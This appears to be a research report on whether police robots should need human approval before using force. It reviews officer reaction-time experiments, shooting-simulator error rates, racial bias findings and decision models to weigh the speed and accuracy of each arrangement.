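# Human Approval of Force by Police Robots: Effects on Speed and Error

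## What human approval of robot force means and why it is disputed

Human approval of robot force is a rule that a police robot may not use force on someone until a person has confirmed that it should. Force here means any physical coercion, from pepper spray and Tasers (electric stun weapons) to firearms and explosives. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the result, a working definition taken from Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari's *Regulating Police Robots*. Supporters of the rule want a person to judge each use of force and answer for it. Critics reply that the rule brings back hurried human decisions, a weakness that a machine might have removed. Researchers do not appear to have tested the rule on an autonomous police robot, so most of the evidence comes from shooting tests with officers, police records, and studies of people who supervise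 machines.

### One encounter, four arrangements

Suppose police send a wheeled robot with a camera and a Taser into a car park where a man is reportedly threatening passers-by. The man turns towards the robot and raises a dark object. The robot's software classifies the object as a handgun and proposes firing the Taser. Whether the robot fires depends on how the police department has divided the work between the machine and its operator.

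Under teleoperation, an officer at a screen drives the robot, aims the Taser and fires it. The software may draw a box around the object or help steady the aim, but the Taser fires only when the officer commands it.

An approval step leaves more to the software, which selects a target and decides when to fire, then waits for an officer to press a button. If the officer does nothing, because she is unsure or still looking, the robot does not fire.

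A veto step reverses that default. The screen shows that the robot will fire in, say, two seconds, and the robot fires unless the officer stops it, so hesitating has the same effect as consenting.

If no human takes part, the robot fires based on its own classification. This is an autonomous force decision, meaning that the machine itself selects a person as a target and chooses when to use force. The same happens under the veto step when nobody intervenes. People were still involved earlier, because somebody armed the robot and set its rules. A department might also have given prior authorisation, which is advance permission to use force within stated limits of place, time and target.

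| Arrangement | Who selects the target and the moment | If the officer does nothing | Usual phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teleoperation | The officer | No force | Human in the loop |
| Approval step | The software proposes, the officer confirms | No force | Human in the loop |
| Veto step | The software, unless the officer stops it | Force | Human on the loop |
| No human part | The software | Force | Human out of the loop |

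The phrases in the last column come mostly from debates about weapons. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), a study of American defence and transport policy, uses "in the loop" for machines that deliver force only on a human command, "on the loop" for machines that a person can override, and "out of the loop" for machines that need no human input. The first category is too broad for this report's question because it covers both teleoperation and the approval step. Only in the approval step does the officer decide after seeing a suggestion from the software.

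Other writers use the phrases even more loosely. In *Policing Police Robots*, an early legal article on the subject, Joh (2016) considers a person "in the loop" if that person keeps some degree of involvement. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, considers people "on the loop" when they supervise a weapon system without authorising each strike, according to Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал*, a Bulgarian report of his interview with The Guardian. His definition does not require that they have a realistic chance to stop any particular strike.

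In practice, the veto step can also be no different from having no human part. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine a weapon whose operator may override its choice of target but has very little time to do so, and they ask whether a human controls it at all. In the car park, the officer could not use her veto if the time allowed for it were shorter than her reaction time.

### Control without judgement

An officer can control every aspect of a weapon system while exercising little if any judgement over the use of force. The American delegation to a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons made this point about an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" in a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote.

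In the car park, the officer has control because the Taser cannot fire without her. Judgement also requires that she would have acted differently if the object had been a phone. If she confirms every proposal, perhaps because the software has been right all week, her button press only adds a delay. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking "automation bias".

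More time would not always solve the problem. Joh points out that the operator may be unable to tell whether the machine has decided well, since even access to the source code may not reveal how it reached its answer. An officer who sees a clear picture of the man's hand can at least check the object herself, but one who sees only a threat score has little basis for judging it except the machine's track record.

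The American delegation also concluded that people can exercise judgement *through* automation, which gives less support to approval steps. On this view, people exercise much of their judgement before the encounter, when they design and test the system and set its limits. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Firlej and Taeihagh found that it did not specify what level was appropriate. A police department could similarly authorise force in advance within narrow limits, for example by allowing a robot to fire only inside one building, on one night, at a person who is already shooting. Much of the disagreement is about whether such prior authorisation is an adequate substitute for having someone look at the person on camera before the robot fires.

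### False alarm and miss

Any of the four arrangements can produce two kinds of error. A false alarm is force used or proposed against someone who poses no threat that would justify it. A miss is a failure to act against someone who does pose such a threat. Both terms depend on whether the person actually poses such a threat, so firing at a man with a convincing toy gun is a false alarm even if anyone would have thought the gun was real.

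An approval step acts differently on the two errors. Take first the encounters with harmless people. If the software proposes force in a share *f* of them, and the officer rejects a share *c* of those proposals, the false alarms that end in force fall to

*f* × (1 − *c*).

Now take the encounters with people who do pose a threat. If the software fails to propose force in a share *m* of them, and the officer rejects a share *r* of its justified proposals or approves them too late, the misses become

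*m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*.

In an invented example, if *f* is 4% and the officer catches three of every four false alarms, the false alarm rate falls to 1%. If *m* is 5% and she blocks or delays one in ten justified proposals, the miss rate rises to 14.5%. Approval can only block or delay force the robot proposes, so it can prevent false alarms but cannot prevent misses unless the officer may also fire without waiting for a proposal. If she approves every proposal by reflex, *c* is zero, and the step adds delay without stopping any false alarms.

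An officer who decides too slowly causes a miss under an approval step if force was needed, and lets a false alarm through under a veto step if it was not. Which error is worse depends on who is in danger. A miss in front of a crowd may lead to deaths, whereas a miss in an empty car park may lead only to the loss of a robot.

### The argument against an approval step

The case against approval can be put in four lines:

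1. Officers use force on the wrong people because they must decide in fractions of a second.
2. A machine could decide faster, and without fear.
3. An approval step returns the decision to a person with the same limits.
4. So the approval step loses the machine's advantage.

Joh makes many of the points in this argument but does not endorse its conclusion. She writes that artificially intelligent machines do not feel fear, disgust or anger, so they might be more reliable than people in split-second decisions about drawing a weapon. On the battlefield, waiting for human approval or veto may waste critical time, and one operator may be responsible for dozens of robots at once. Yet she thinks that until there are policies on control, security and accountability, it makes sense to ban police robots that decide on their own whether to use force.

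The first three lines are all empirical claims, but they are not equally strong. One is that haste causes officers' errors. Haste is surely one cause, but an officer may also err because the light is poor or because the caller wrongly reported a gun, and those errors could occur however much time the officer had. Shooting tests and police records can help measure how much haste contributes.

The claim about machines conflates speed with accuracy. Few people would dispute that software can classify an image faster than a person can. But that speed is no advantage if the software mistakes phones for handguns, and a machine's lack of fear does not correct a wrong classification. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes all armed police robots, notes that face recognition, gunshot detection and licence-plate readers frequently produce false positives. Those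 systems are too different to provide an error rate for a weapon detector on a robot, but their failures are a reason to require one before accepting the claim.

The claim that the approving person has "the same limits" seems only half right, because an officer at a desk is not in the line of fire. Isaacs and colleagues report the view of proponents that fear and stress impair officers' judgement on the scene, and that force used at a distance would be more judicious. If the proponents are correct, distance already removes much of the fear, whether the robot is teleoperated, needs approval or is fully autonomous. The approving officer still has a human reaction time, and she has an added limit because she knows the scene mainly through the robot's sensors. EFF argues that an officer on the scene will generally have better information about dangers, and about chances to calm things down, than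 one looking at a laptop miles away.

The conclusion also assumes that the encounter demands a decision within a second or so. Officers may have to act at once to protect themselves, but a robot does not have to fear for its life, as Governing, a magazine about American state and local government, observes. Isaacs and colleagues list the ability to hold fire in ambiguous situations among the claimed benefits of robots. When only the robot is at risk, the speed lost to an approval step may matter little.

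### The case for a person

Defenders of approval say that a person brings context, restraint and accountability. The most concrete example of context is from Chula Vista, California, where police send camera drones to emergency calls. Isaacs and colleagues describe a call about a man waving a gun. The drone's operator saw that the "gun" was a lighter and told the officers on their way that the man was not armed. The incident is close to the car-park case and shows that a remote viewer can correct a dangerous mistake. But it is a single anecdote, the mistake came from the initial report rather than from software, and nobody was waiting for the operator to authorise a shot.

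It is harder to be confident that human approval leads to restraint. A person may decline to use force that the rules would permit, or try talking first, but distance could weaken that inclination. Isaacs and colleagues warn that operators may be more willing to use force on someone they see on a screen than on someone they face in person. They add that if several people watch and share the decision, each may feel less responsible, or the calmer people may prevail. They ask for more study, which seems right because researchers have measured little of this with police.

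Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said in November 2026 that machines cannot assess context as humans can and that objects cannot answer for what goes wrong. His remarks, reported in Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*, were about war. EFF raises the same worry about accountability in policing and asks whether the programmer or the department that deployed the robot would be blamed for a wrongful shooting. With an approval step, there is at least an identifiable officer who approved the force. But if she had one second to consider an unexplained proposal, she had little chance of rejecting it.

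Türk also made the stronger claim that a machine must never have the power to decide whether a human being survives. Someone who holds that view would want a person to decide even if it led to more errors. Experiments can measure how an approval step affects speed and error, but they cannot settle whether the principle justifies any added delay or errors.

### What police use today

Armed police robots have been rare, and the documented ones have used force under human command. The Policing Project, a research group at New York University's law school, reports that American police have not used a robot for lethal force since 2016, when Dallas officers killed a gunman with explosives carried by a remotely operated bomb-disposal robot. Isaacs and colleagues report that police abroad have used robots fitted with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs.

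Some of these machines move on their own, which is easy to confuse with deciding on their own to use force. Firlej and Taeihagh separate four functions of a weapon system (mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger), any of which may be automatic while the others are not. Joh describes the Chinese AnBot as able to patrol independently, but it grabs people or uses its electric riot-control device only when a remote operator commands it. In this report's terms, AnBot's force is teleoperated even though it patrols autonomously.

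Companies have gradually moved towards arming more machines. Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a Taser-carrying drone in 2022 and then paused the project. In the EFF article *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, Guariglia (2026) reports that the head of Skydio, a major supplier of police drones, now calls it misguided for companies to forbid particular uses of their products, though he was answering a question about military customers. Guariglia also mentions planned school trials of drones that can fire irritants.

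None of these accounts identifies a police robot that selected a person and used force on its own in 2025 or 2026. EFF said in an earlier article that it had yet to see autonomous armed robots in domestic policing, and it named no such system in its June 2026 article warning about armed drones. As a campaigning group, it would presumably have publicised one if it had known of any. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that no such case occurred, but not proof, because police agencies often fail to disclose basic facts about the technology they use, as Isaacs and colleagues complain.

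Reports conflict on whether armies already use weapons that can strike without human approval. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* relays New York Times reporting that Russia has deployed drones in Ukraine that can identify and strike targets without a final human decision. The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb 'killer robots'* says that AI-assisted drones in Ukraine and Gaza have remained under human control. British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

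Police departments could face the same choice without any great technical advance. When the robot maker iRobot worked with Taser's manufacturer on an armed robot, an iRobot vice president said there was "no way" the company would let the machine use force by itself. Joh commented that this restraint, like the Pentagon's at the time, was a matter of policy, not technology.

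## How fast a person can decide to use force

An officer with a gun already aimed takes about a quarter of a second to respond to a plain signal, and about half a second if she must first decide whether the signal calls for a shot. Drawing a pistol adds roughly another second. These are averages from laboratory tests in which nobody was in danger. An officer who approves a robot's proposal saves the time it takes to draw because she only has to press a button, but she still has to look at the scene and decide.

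### Seeing, recognising, choosing and moving

When the man in the car park turns and raises a dark object, an officer facing him has to see the object, recognise it as a handgun or a phone, decide whether to fire, and move her finger if she does. These stages overlap, so researchers cannot time each one cleanly, but they can compare tasks that demand more or less of each.

Identifying an object takes time because sharp vision covers only about two degrees, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length, so the eyes must first move to the object. Martaindale (2021), in *Improving the Accuracy of Firearm Identification in a Dynamic Use of Force*, put eye-trackers on criminal justice students and showed them life-sized videos of armed and unarmed suspects. Students without firearm-recognition training took an average of 0.46 seconds to settle their gaze on the object a suspect held once it was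 visible. Until then they saw it only in blurred peripheral vision, where the brain fills in missing detail partly from expectation.

The Force Science Institute, which researches police shootings and trains officers, tried to measure how long recognition and choice take. Its researchers gave 102 experienced Arizona officers non-firing pistols and put a board of coloured lights in front of them, according to *Can cops really avoid 'extra' shots?*, an article on the police news site Police1. In the easiest test, officers pulled the trigger when a green light came on. They took 0.25 seconds on average to start the pull. Psychologists call this a simple reaction because it involves one signal and one response.

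In a harder test, officers were to fire only if all three bulbs in a cluster lit up, and to hold fire if one or two did. Their average time rose by 0.31 seconds, to 0.56 seconds. The finger movement was the same, so most of the extra time presumably went on recognising the signal and choosing what to do.

Real objects are harder to identify than bulbs. *"Engineering Resilience" Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions* (Taylor, 2021) tested 313 officers on a video simulator. A man with his hands in his pockets suddenly pulled out either a gun or a phone and pointed it at the officer. According to *Study*, Remsberg's summary for police readers, when the man pulled a gun, officers who already had their pistol aimed fired after 0.51 seconds on average.

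Movement takes up a small part of the response time when the gun is already out, but the largest part when it is holstered. *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (Blair, Pollock and colleagues, 2011) reports an earlier light test with officers from Tempe, Arizona, in which the finger movement took 0.08 of the 0.31 seconds between light and shot. To test officers with holstered guns, Sandel, Martaindale and Blair (2020), in *A scientific examination of the 21-foot rule*, filmed 57 officers as they questioned an actor, who then charged from 21 feet (6.4 metres) with an electrified training knife. The 50 officers who managed to fire took 1.43 seconds on average. They touched the weapon or holster after 0.32 seconds, took another 0.68 to draw, and spent the last 0.43 raising the gun and firing.

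| What the officer had to do | Gun at the start | Average time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pull the trigger at a green light | Aimed | 0.25 s | Police1 |
| Fire only if a suspect starts to raise a visible gun | Aimed | 0.39 s | Blair and colleagues |
| Fire at a gun but not at a phone | Aimed | 0.51 s | Remsberg |
| Fire only if all three bulbs light up | Aimed | 0.56 s | Police1 |
| Fire at a gun but not at a phone | Held at navel height | 0.62 s | Remsberg |
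| Fire at a charging attacker | Holstered | 1.43 s | Sandel and colleagues |

The light-board times stop when the trigger begins to move, so they are slightly shorter than times measured to the shot. An officer approving a robot's use of force with her finger on the button most resembles the officers who started with an aimed gun, so half a second is a reasonable guess at her best time on an ambiguous object, excluding delays in the network or in getting her attention. It is only a guess because these officers watched a suspect directly or on a large screen and did not also have to read a machine's proposal.

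### When the suspect moves first

Aiming a gun at a suspect gives an officer less of an advantage than one might expect. Blair and colleagues sent 24 men, mostly members of police tactical (SWAT) teams, from room to room in an abandoned school, where 30 students played armed suspects. In each room the officer turned round with his pistol aimed at a suspect ten feet away, who held a gun pointed at the ground or at their own head, and ordered the suspect to put it down. The researchers had told four in five suspects to try to shoot the officer whenever they chose, and the rest to surrender. Both sides fired wax marking rounds.

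Blair and colleagues found that suspects fired an average of 0.38 seconds after they began to move, and officers fired an average of 0.39 seconds after the same movement. Officers fired first in 39% of the 159 exchanges that the researchers could time, suspects fired first in 49%, and the rest were tied. The suspects had already decided to shoot, while the officers had to notice the movement, interpret it and choose a response before firing. Even when an officer fired first, the lead was under 0.2 seconds, so the suspect would probably still have fired.

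The sample was small, and the researchers dropped 33 of the 192 shooting exchanges, mostly because suspects fired before the officer had finished his first command. They regard their figures as a best case for officers. The rooms were well lit, nobody walked about, and the officers knew they would meet people with guns. The officers also never had to work out whether an object was a gun, which is the hard part of the car-park case. They shot none of the suspects who surrendered.

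The experiment also could not measure how dangerous it is to wait, because most of the suspects attacked on the researchers' instructions. On the street, a far smaller share of people holding a gun at their side may be about to fire. Blair and colleagues argue that an officer who fired first at such close range, after repeated warnings and without cover, could be acting reasonably. They reject the idea that officers should shoot everyone who has a gun and does not comply, and they recommend that officers use distance and cover to avoid the situation.

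If the suspect is aiming at a person, an officer who waited for the gun to come up before approving force would usually be too late to prevent the first shot. She could approve earlier, based on the man's posture or his refusal to drop the gun, but she would be judging on weaker evidence. None of these experiments measured whether a machine could sense the movement, classify it and fire within 0.38 seconds, so they do not establish that a robot acting without approval would fire before the suspect.

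Attackers with knives leave officers slightly more time. Sandel and colleagues timed 76 students running 21 feet, the distance that some police trainers treat as safe, and the average was 1.5 seconds. Officers took about as long, 1.43 seconds on average, to draw and fire at an actor charging at them. A separate group of 152 officers took 1.80 seconds to draw and fire when a bulb lit up. This difference does not show that danger makes officers faster, because the two groups were different and the 1.43-second average leaves out seven officers who never got their gun out of the holster.

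The most useful finding in that paper may be that an experienced officer gained time by sidestepping, without having to decide any faster. Attackers touched him with a chalk-edged knife in 33% of trials when he stood still and in about 5% when he sidestepped.

Officers take longer to respond when an encounter is less predictable. In a Force Science experiment built around a traffic stop, officers did not know which of three trials would turn violent, and some took nearly 2.5 seconds to move, draw and return aimed fire, Police1 reports. Force Science also says it has reviewed real shootings with response times above three seconds. Attackers may need much less time. A person lying face down with a gun in his waistband can draw and fire in a third of a second, according to Force Science figures in Police Magazine.

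### Stopping also takes time

An officer who has started firing cannot stop immediately. In another of the light-board tests, officers pulled the trigger repeatedly and were supposed to stop when the light went out. On average they completed one more shot and had begun another before they stopped, and the slowest pulled the trigger six more times. Police1 describes a separate test in which fewer than a third of the shooters stopped without firing extra rounds. As a rule of thumb, the brain may need about 0.3 seconds to evaluate a new signal and at least another 0.16 seconds to cancel a movement under way.

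An approving officer could have the same problem. If the man's hand turns and she sees a phone just as her finger goes down, she may know she is wrong and still complete the press. Requiring two separate actions to confirm would give her a chance to stop, but it would add delay. Vetoing is a different task because she has to start an action. The choice times in the table are a better guide for that task, and they suggest that a half-second veto window would often close before she responded.

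Force Science has a commercial interest in how people read these results. It sells a five-day certification course that covers the light-board findings, and in 2025 it ran a session at a trade show with VirTra, a maker of police training simulators, according to Police1's *The science of split-second decisions*. It also provides expert testimony, and findings about unavoidable extra shots are useful to an officer on trial. Bill Lewinski, its founder, has presented his findings to investigators, grand juries and jurors on behalf of officers, Police Magazine reports.

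The basic reaction times are still credible. Other research puts simple visual reactions at about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, and Lewinski told Police1 that Force Science had no part in Blair's study. But several of Blair's co-authors worked at a police training centre, so they were not complete outsiders. Force Science's claims about why a particular officer fired need more caution, because a light-board test can show that stopping takes time but not that the officer was trying to stop.

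### Why faster decisions are less accurate

An officer can respond sooner if she accepts more mistakes. The police experiments show signs of this speed-accuracy trade-off. In the most complex light-board test, officers learned to anticipate the pattern of lights and cut their average time from 0.56 to 0.46 seconds, but the share of rounds they fired wrongly rose from 3% to 8%. The two tasks were not identical, so haste may not explain the whole increase in errors.

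Taylor's simulator offers a stronger comparison because he assigned officers to gun positions at random. Holding the pistol at navel height instead of aiming it delayed officers' shots by 0.11 seconds. It also cut the share of officers who shot the man with the phone from 64% to 30%, Wyoming Public Media (2020) reports. When the object was a gun, all the officers shot in either position. The extra time may not be the only reason fewer officers shot the man with the phone. Remsberg relays Taylor's suggestion that an officer's arms and raised pistol can block the view of the suspect's hands.

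Psychologists often describe the trade-off with the drift-diffusion model. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017) applied it to a computer game in which people press "Shoot" or "Don't Shoot" when a figure appears holding an object. In the model, the person keeps a running total of evidence. Signs of a gun push the total up and signs of a harmless object push it down, but every glimpse is noisy, so the total fluctuates. The person shoots if the total reaches an upper boundary and holds fire if it reaches a lower one.

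Four quantities matter most. The drift, *v*, is the average strength of the evidence per second. The boundary separation, *a*, is how much evidence the person demands before acting. The starting point reflects any initial leaning towards one answer. A separate allowance covers the time spent taking in the image and moving the finger. If *s* is the amount of noise and the person starts midway between the boundaries, two standard results follow:

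error probability = 1 / (1 + exp(*va*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/2*v*) × tanh(*va*/2*s*²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which climbs from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. Set *v* = 2 and *s* = 1, and vary only the caution:

| Boundary separation *a* | Mean decision time | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.12 s | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.34 s | 5% |
| 3 | 0.75 s | 0.2% |

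Halving the separation from 1.5 to 0.75 shortens the decision by 0.22 seconds and almost quadruples the errors. These values are illustrative and were not estimated from police officers. The times also leave out seeing and moving. If those took 0.3 seconds, the total times for the first two rows would be 0.42 and 0.64 seconds.

Extra time helps only if the person can use it to learn more. With *v* = 1, as when the picture is dim, a separation of 1.5 gives 18% errors and a decision time of 0.48 seconds, which is slower and less accurate than before. As *v* approaches zero, the error rate approaches 50% however cautious the person is. An approving officer who cannot see the man's hand would gain little by looking at the same image for another second.

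The starting point also affects speed and error. Suppose a caller has reported a gun, and the officer starts 70% of the way towards "shoot" with *v* = 2 and *a* = 1.5. Her average decision about an armed man then takes 0.22 seconds instead of 0.34, and she fails to shoot only about 1% of armed men. But she shoots 16% of harmless people, up from 5%. A robot's proposal to fire could have the same effect as the caller's report, and the officer would feel she was deciding quickly and well.

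The model also helps explain how time pressure changes racial bias. When players of the shooting game have 630 milliseconds to respond, they tend to shoot unarmed Black targets more often than unarmed white ones. With 850 milliseconds, the bias tends to appear in response times instead. Pleskac and colleagues attribute the shift to boundary separation, because people settle for less evidence under a tighter deadline. The simple version of the model assumes that the evidence has a constant average strength, but in practice the evidence changes as a hand comes out of a pocket. The model is therefore more useful for understanding the trade-off between speed and accuracy than for predicting what an officer would do in a particular encounter.

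### What training can and cannot change

Good training can make decisions more accurate without slowing them down. Martaindale gave about half of his 87 students roughly 20 minutes of practice at spotting firearms in pictures and videos. The others got equivalent practice at spotting vowels, and both groups had a short refresher the next day. In the final test, the firearms group made 22 errors and the vowel group made 61. The firearms group also looked at the object sooner, after 0.39 seconds compared with 0.46. They named a gun aloud slightly faster, but that difference could have been chance. In terms of the model, they seem to have extracted better evidence from the same scene. However, the students only called out what they saw and didn't have to decide whether to fire.

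Results were more mixed for police cadets using live ammunition. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, Heusler and Sutter (2022) compared 90 minutes of training in where to look with 90 minutes of conventional firearms practice, and had usable results for 60 German cadets. The gaze training improved decisions to shoot armed suspects more than conventional practice did, but there was no considerable difference for unarmed suspects. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that such training prevents shootings of unarmed suspects. After gaze training, cadets fired sooner than they had before it, but did not hit the attacker any sooner.

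A 2026 review of 15 eye-tracking studies, *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, found that officers who decided accurately consistently used their eyes efficiently. That fits Martaindale's result, although looking in the right places may be a result of officers' skill rather than a cause of it. For someone approving force through a camera, the equivalent skill would be knowing which part of the image to check, which a department could presumably teach.

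Training can also shorten reactions, and it can teach officers to keep their distance or hold the gun lower so that they have more time to begin with. But it cannot widen the narrow field of sharp vision, let the eye take in new detail while it jumps from one point to another, or eliminate the time a nerve signal and a muscle movement take. Kliem, who edits Force Science's newsletter, makes this point in *Aligning research on human performance across high-stakes professions*. The article is advocacy on behalf of officers and presents no data, but this point is hard to dispute. If an approval rule allowed an officer only 0.3 seconds, she would have time to react to the proposal but almost none to judge it, however well trained she was.

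## How often officers err in shooting tests

In the best-known shooting test, a computer game, police officers shot about 4% of unarmed men when they had 0.85 seconds to respond and about 15% when they had 0.63 seconds. In a more realistic video simulator, 62% of officers who had heard that a man might have a gun shot him when he pulled out a phone. The figures differ mainly because the tasks do. They are better evidence of what makes errors more or less common, and none of them is an estimate of how often officers err on the street.

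### The first-person shooter task

Psychologists call the game the first-person shooter task. Researchers have been developing it since 2000, according to *Police Officer's Dilemma*, a University of Colorado web page about the project. In *Across the Thin Blue Line*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2007) gave it to officers and civilians, using photographs of 50 men, half of them Black and half white. Each man appeared once with a gun and once with a wallet, a drink can or a phone.

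A round begins with up to three empty scenes, such as a park or the front of an apartment building. Another scene follows, and a man appears in it after an unpredictable wait. The object in his hand takes up about 0.2% of the view, so the player has to search for it. She presses one button to shoot or another to hold fire, and the round times out if she presses neither within 0.85 seconds. She then sees her score. Players had 16 practice rounds and 100 real ones.

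| | He has a gun | He has a harmless object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player shoots | +10 points | −20 points |
| Player holds fire | −40 points | +5 points |

A player loses 10 points for a timeout. The 40-point penalty represents the gunman shooting the player, and it strongly affects the best strategy. If *p* is the chance that the man is armed, shooting earns 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) points on average, and holding fire earns 5(1 − *p*) − 40*p*. Shooting scores higher on average whenever *p* is above one third. A player who wants a high score should therefore sometimes shoot a man who is probably unarmed, which few police departments would want their officers to do.

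### Officers compared with civilians

Correll and colleagues recruited 124 officers in Denver, 113 officers from 14 states at a training seminar, and 127 civilians at Denver vehicle-licensing offices. Participants had 0.85 seconds to respond in each round. Across the three groups, they pressed the wrong button in 4.7% of rounds and ran out of time in another 4.8%. The researchers wanted more errors to analyse, so they gave a further 31 officers and 45 civilians only 0.63 seconds. Wrong button presses rose to 16% and timeouts to 17%.

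The paper does not list false alarms and misses separately, but one can estimate them from two averages that it does give. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well players tell guns from other objects. The criterion, *c*, measures which way they lean. Zero means no lean, and a negative value means a lean towards shooting. In signal detection theory, a standard framework for such tests,

false alarm rate = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

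miss rate = Φ(−*d′*/2 + *c*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Officers with 0.63 seconds had a *d′* of 2.27 and a *c* of −0.10. That gives Φ(−1.035), or about 15%, for false alarms and Φ(−1.235), or about 11%, for misses. The same calculation for civilians gives about 32% and 17%. With 0.85 seconds, officers come out at about 4% for both errors, and civilians at about 6% and 5%. The estimates leave out timeouts, and they are rough because they start from group averages. Combined, though, they come close to the overall error rates in the paper.

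Officers made fewer mistakes than civilians, particularly when rushed. They were also about 0.01 seconds faster in the slower version of the test, so they did not avoid mistakes by taking longer.

The difference between the two deadlines matters more for the approval step. Officers given an extra 0.22 seconds made false alarms about a quarter as often. This supports the claim that haste causes errors, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the 31 officers in the faster game all came from one police district, and that game penalised late answers twice as heavily.

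If the button controlled a robot, a timeout would block force under an approval step and let it go ahead under a veto step. With a 0.63-second deadline, players timed out about as often as they answered wrongly, so a department that counted only wrong answers would miss about half the failures.

Training may explain some of the officers' advantage. Officers who had done more practice searches of buildings, against actors with non-lethal weapons, were slightly better at telling guns from other objects. Classroom lessons, firing-range practice and video training did not predict performance. The correlations were weak and the officers were volunteers, and Correll and colleagues want others to replicate the findings.

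### Racial bias in speed and in errors

Racial bias in a shooting test can appear in how quickly players decide or in the mistakes they make. Correll's first experiments, published in 2002 and starting with a group of 40, found both kinds, depending on how long players had to decide. Rushed players told guns from harmless objects equally well whatever the race of the man holding them, but they set a lower threshold for shooting Black men.

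In the 2007 experiments, officers showed the bias in speed about as strongly as civilians did. They shot armed Black men about 0.01 seconds sooner than armed white men, and took about 0.015 seconds longer to clear unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. The bias in errors appeared mostly among civilians. By the formulas above, civilians in the rushed game shot about 35% of unarmed Black men and 29% of unarmed white men. Officers shot about 13% and 17%, and the officers' difference could be chance.

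Correll and colleagues suggest that training helps officers override stereotypes without removing them. In their early data, 39 recruits who had not yet received weapons training showed bias in both speed and errors, as civilians did. That fits the explanation, although following the same recruits through their careers would provide more convincing evidence. When students practised the game, the bias in their errors faded within a session but had returned two days later.

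Results from other studies are less consistent. An earlier test of 50 Florida officers, which Correll and colleagues discuss, found racial bias in errors during the first half of the session but not the second. *The World Is Not Black and White* (Sadler, Correll and colleagues) again found anti-Black bias in the response times of officers and students when the game included more than two ethnic groups. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, a more recent comparison of police and civilians, used Arab and white men as targets and found bias in both errors and speed. The bias in errors arose mainly because participants made fewer errors about armed Arab men than about armed white men. *Pulling away from the trigger*, a laboratory study, similarly found a racial difference in decisions about armed men but none for unarmed men. Both results are evidence of bias, but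 neither shows that participants were more likely to shoot unarmed men from the minority group.

A delay of 0.015 seconds would rarely matter if an officer had several seconds to approve force. It could matter if the officer had only a very short time to veto it, because an officer who took longer to decide against using force on an unarmed Black man would more often be too late to stop the robot.

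### Which part of the decision race changes

Error rates alone cannot show whether a player was ready to shoot before seeing the object or misread it afterwards. Pleskac and colleagues tried to separate the two by fitting the drift-diffusion model to data from four experiments with 318 white students. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary and then decides.

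Students showed no sign of starting closer to "shoot" when the man was Black. Race instead changed the strength of the evidence. Across the four experiments, evidence for shooting accumulated faster when a Black man held a gun than when a white man did. The corresponding effect for harmless objects was smaller and uncertain. Students also needed slightly more evidence before deciding about Black men, perhaps because they were trying to control their own bias.

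If this is correct, telling people to slow down would prevent some wrongful shootings but would not remove the bias in how they interpret the evidence. Pleskac and colleagues suggest that training people to concentrate on the object might work better. They warn that the participants were students playing a simplified game, and that researchers should first check the results with officers in more realistic settings.

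*How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) applied the same model to officers. The man's race affected officers' starting point when they knew nothing about him in advance, but it did not affect how they accumulated evidence, and their decisions showed no racial bias. Among students, race affected how they accumulated evidence and led them to shoot Black men more often. Telling players the man's race beforehand removed the bias in both groups.

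The reason that information helped is unclear. Players may have had time to suppress a stereotype before they had to judge the object. Designing an approval screen around this finding would be premature, because on the street a suspect's description comes with much other information, including possibly mistaken reports of weapons.

### False information before the encounter

In their first experiment, Johnson and colleagues directly tested the effect of warnings about weapons. They recruited 102 students and 51 officers from four Midwestern police departments, and gave them 0.65 seconds to respond. Before each round, participants read a short message describing the suspect's race and sex. In half the rounds, the message also said that he was armed, which was true three times out of four. When the message did not mention a weapon, he was armed one time in four.

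Officers erred in 15.1% of rounds and students in 21.2%. For the two groups together, a warning increased false alarms (shooting an unarmed man) from 14.7% to 20.2% and reduced misses (not shooting an armed man) from 22.0% to 15.9%. Players were right to give the warning some weight because it was usually accurate, but when it was wrong, it made them more likely to shoot an unarmed man.

In the fitted model, the warning mainly changed how players accumulated evidence. A gun became stronger evidence for shooting, and a harmless object became weaker evidence for holding fire, so players who expected a gun seem to have read the same picture differently. The players' starting point moved slightly towards holding fire rather than towards shooting. This surprised Johnson and colleagues enough that they ran another experiment to check the measure.

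The effect was much larger in a police simulator. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, Taylor randomly assigned 306 serving officers to receive different information about the same call. Taylor told the television station WRTV that the call concerned a trespasser. On the screen, officers met a man who matched the description and had his hands in his pockets. He soon pulled out an object quickly, and for some officers it was a phone.

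Taylor found that 62% of officers who had heard that a man with a phone might have a gun shot him. Among officers who received an update that he "appeared to be talking on a cellphone", 6% shot him, according to Forensic's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*. Taylor assigned the information at random, so the 56-percentage-point difference is strong evidence that the information caused officers to shoot.

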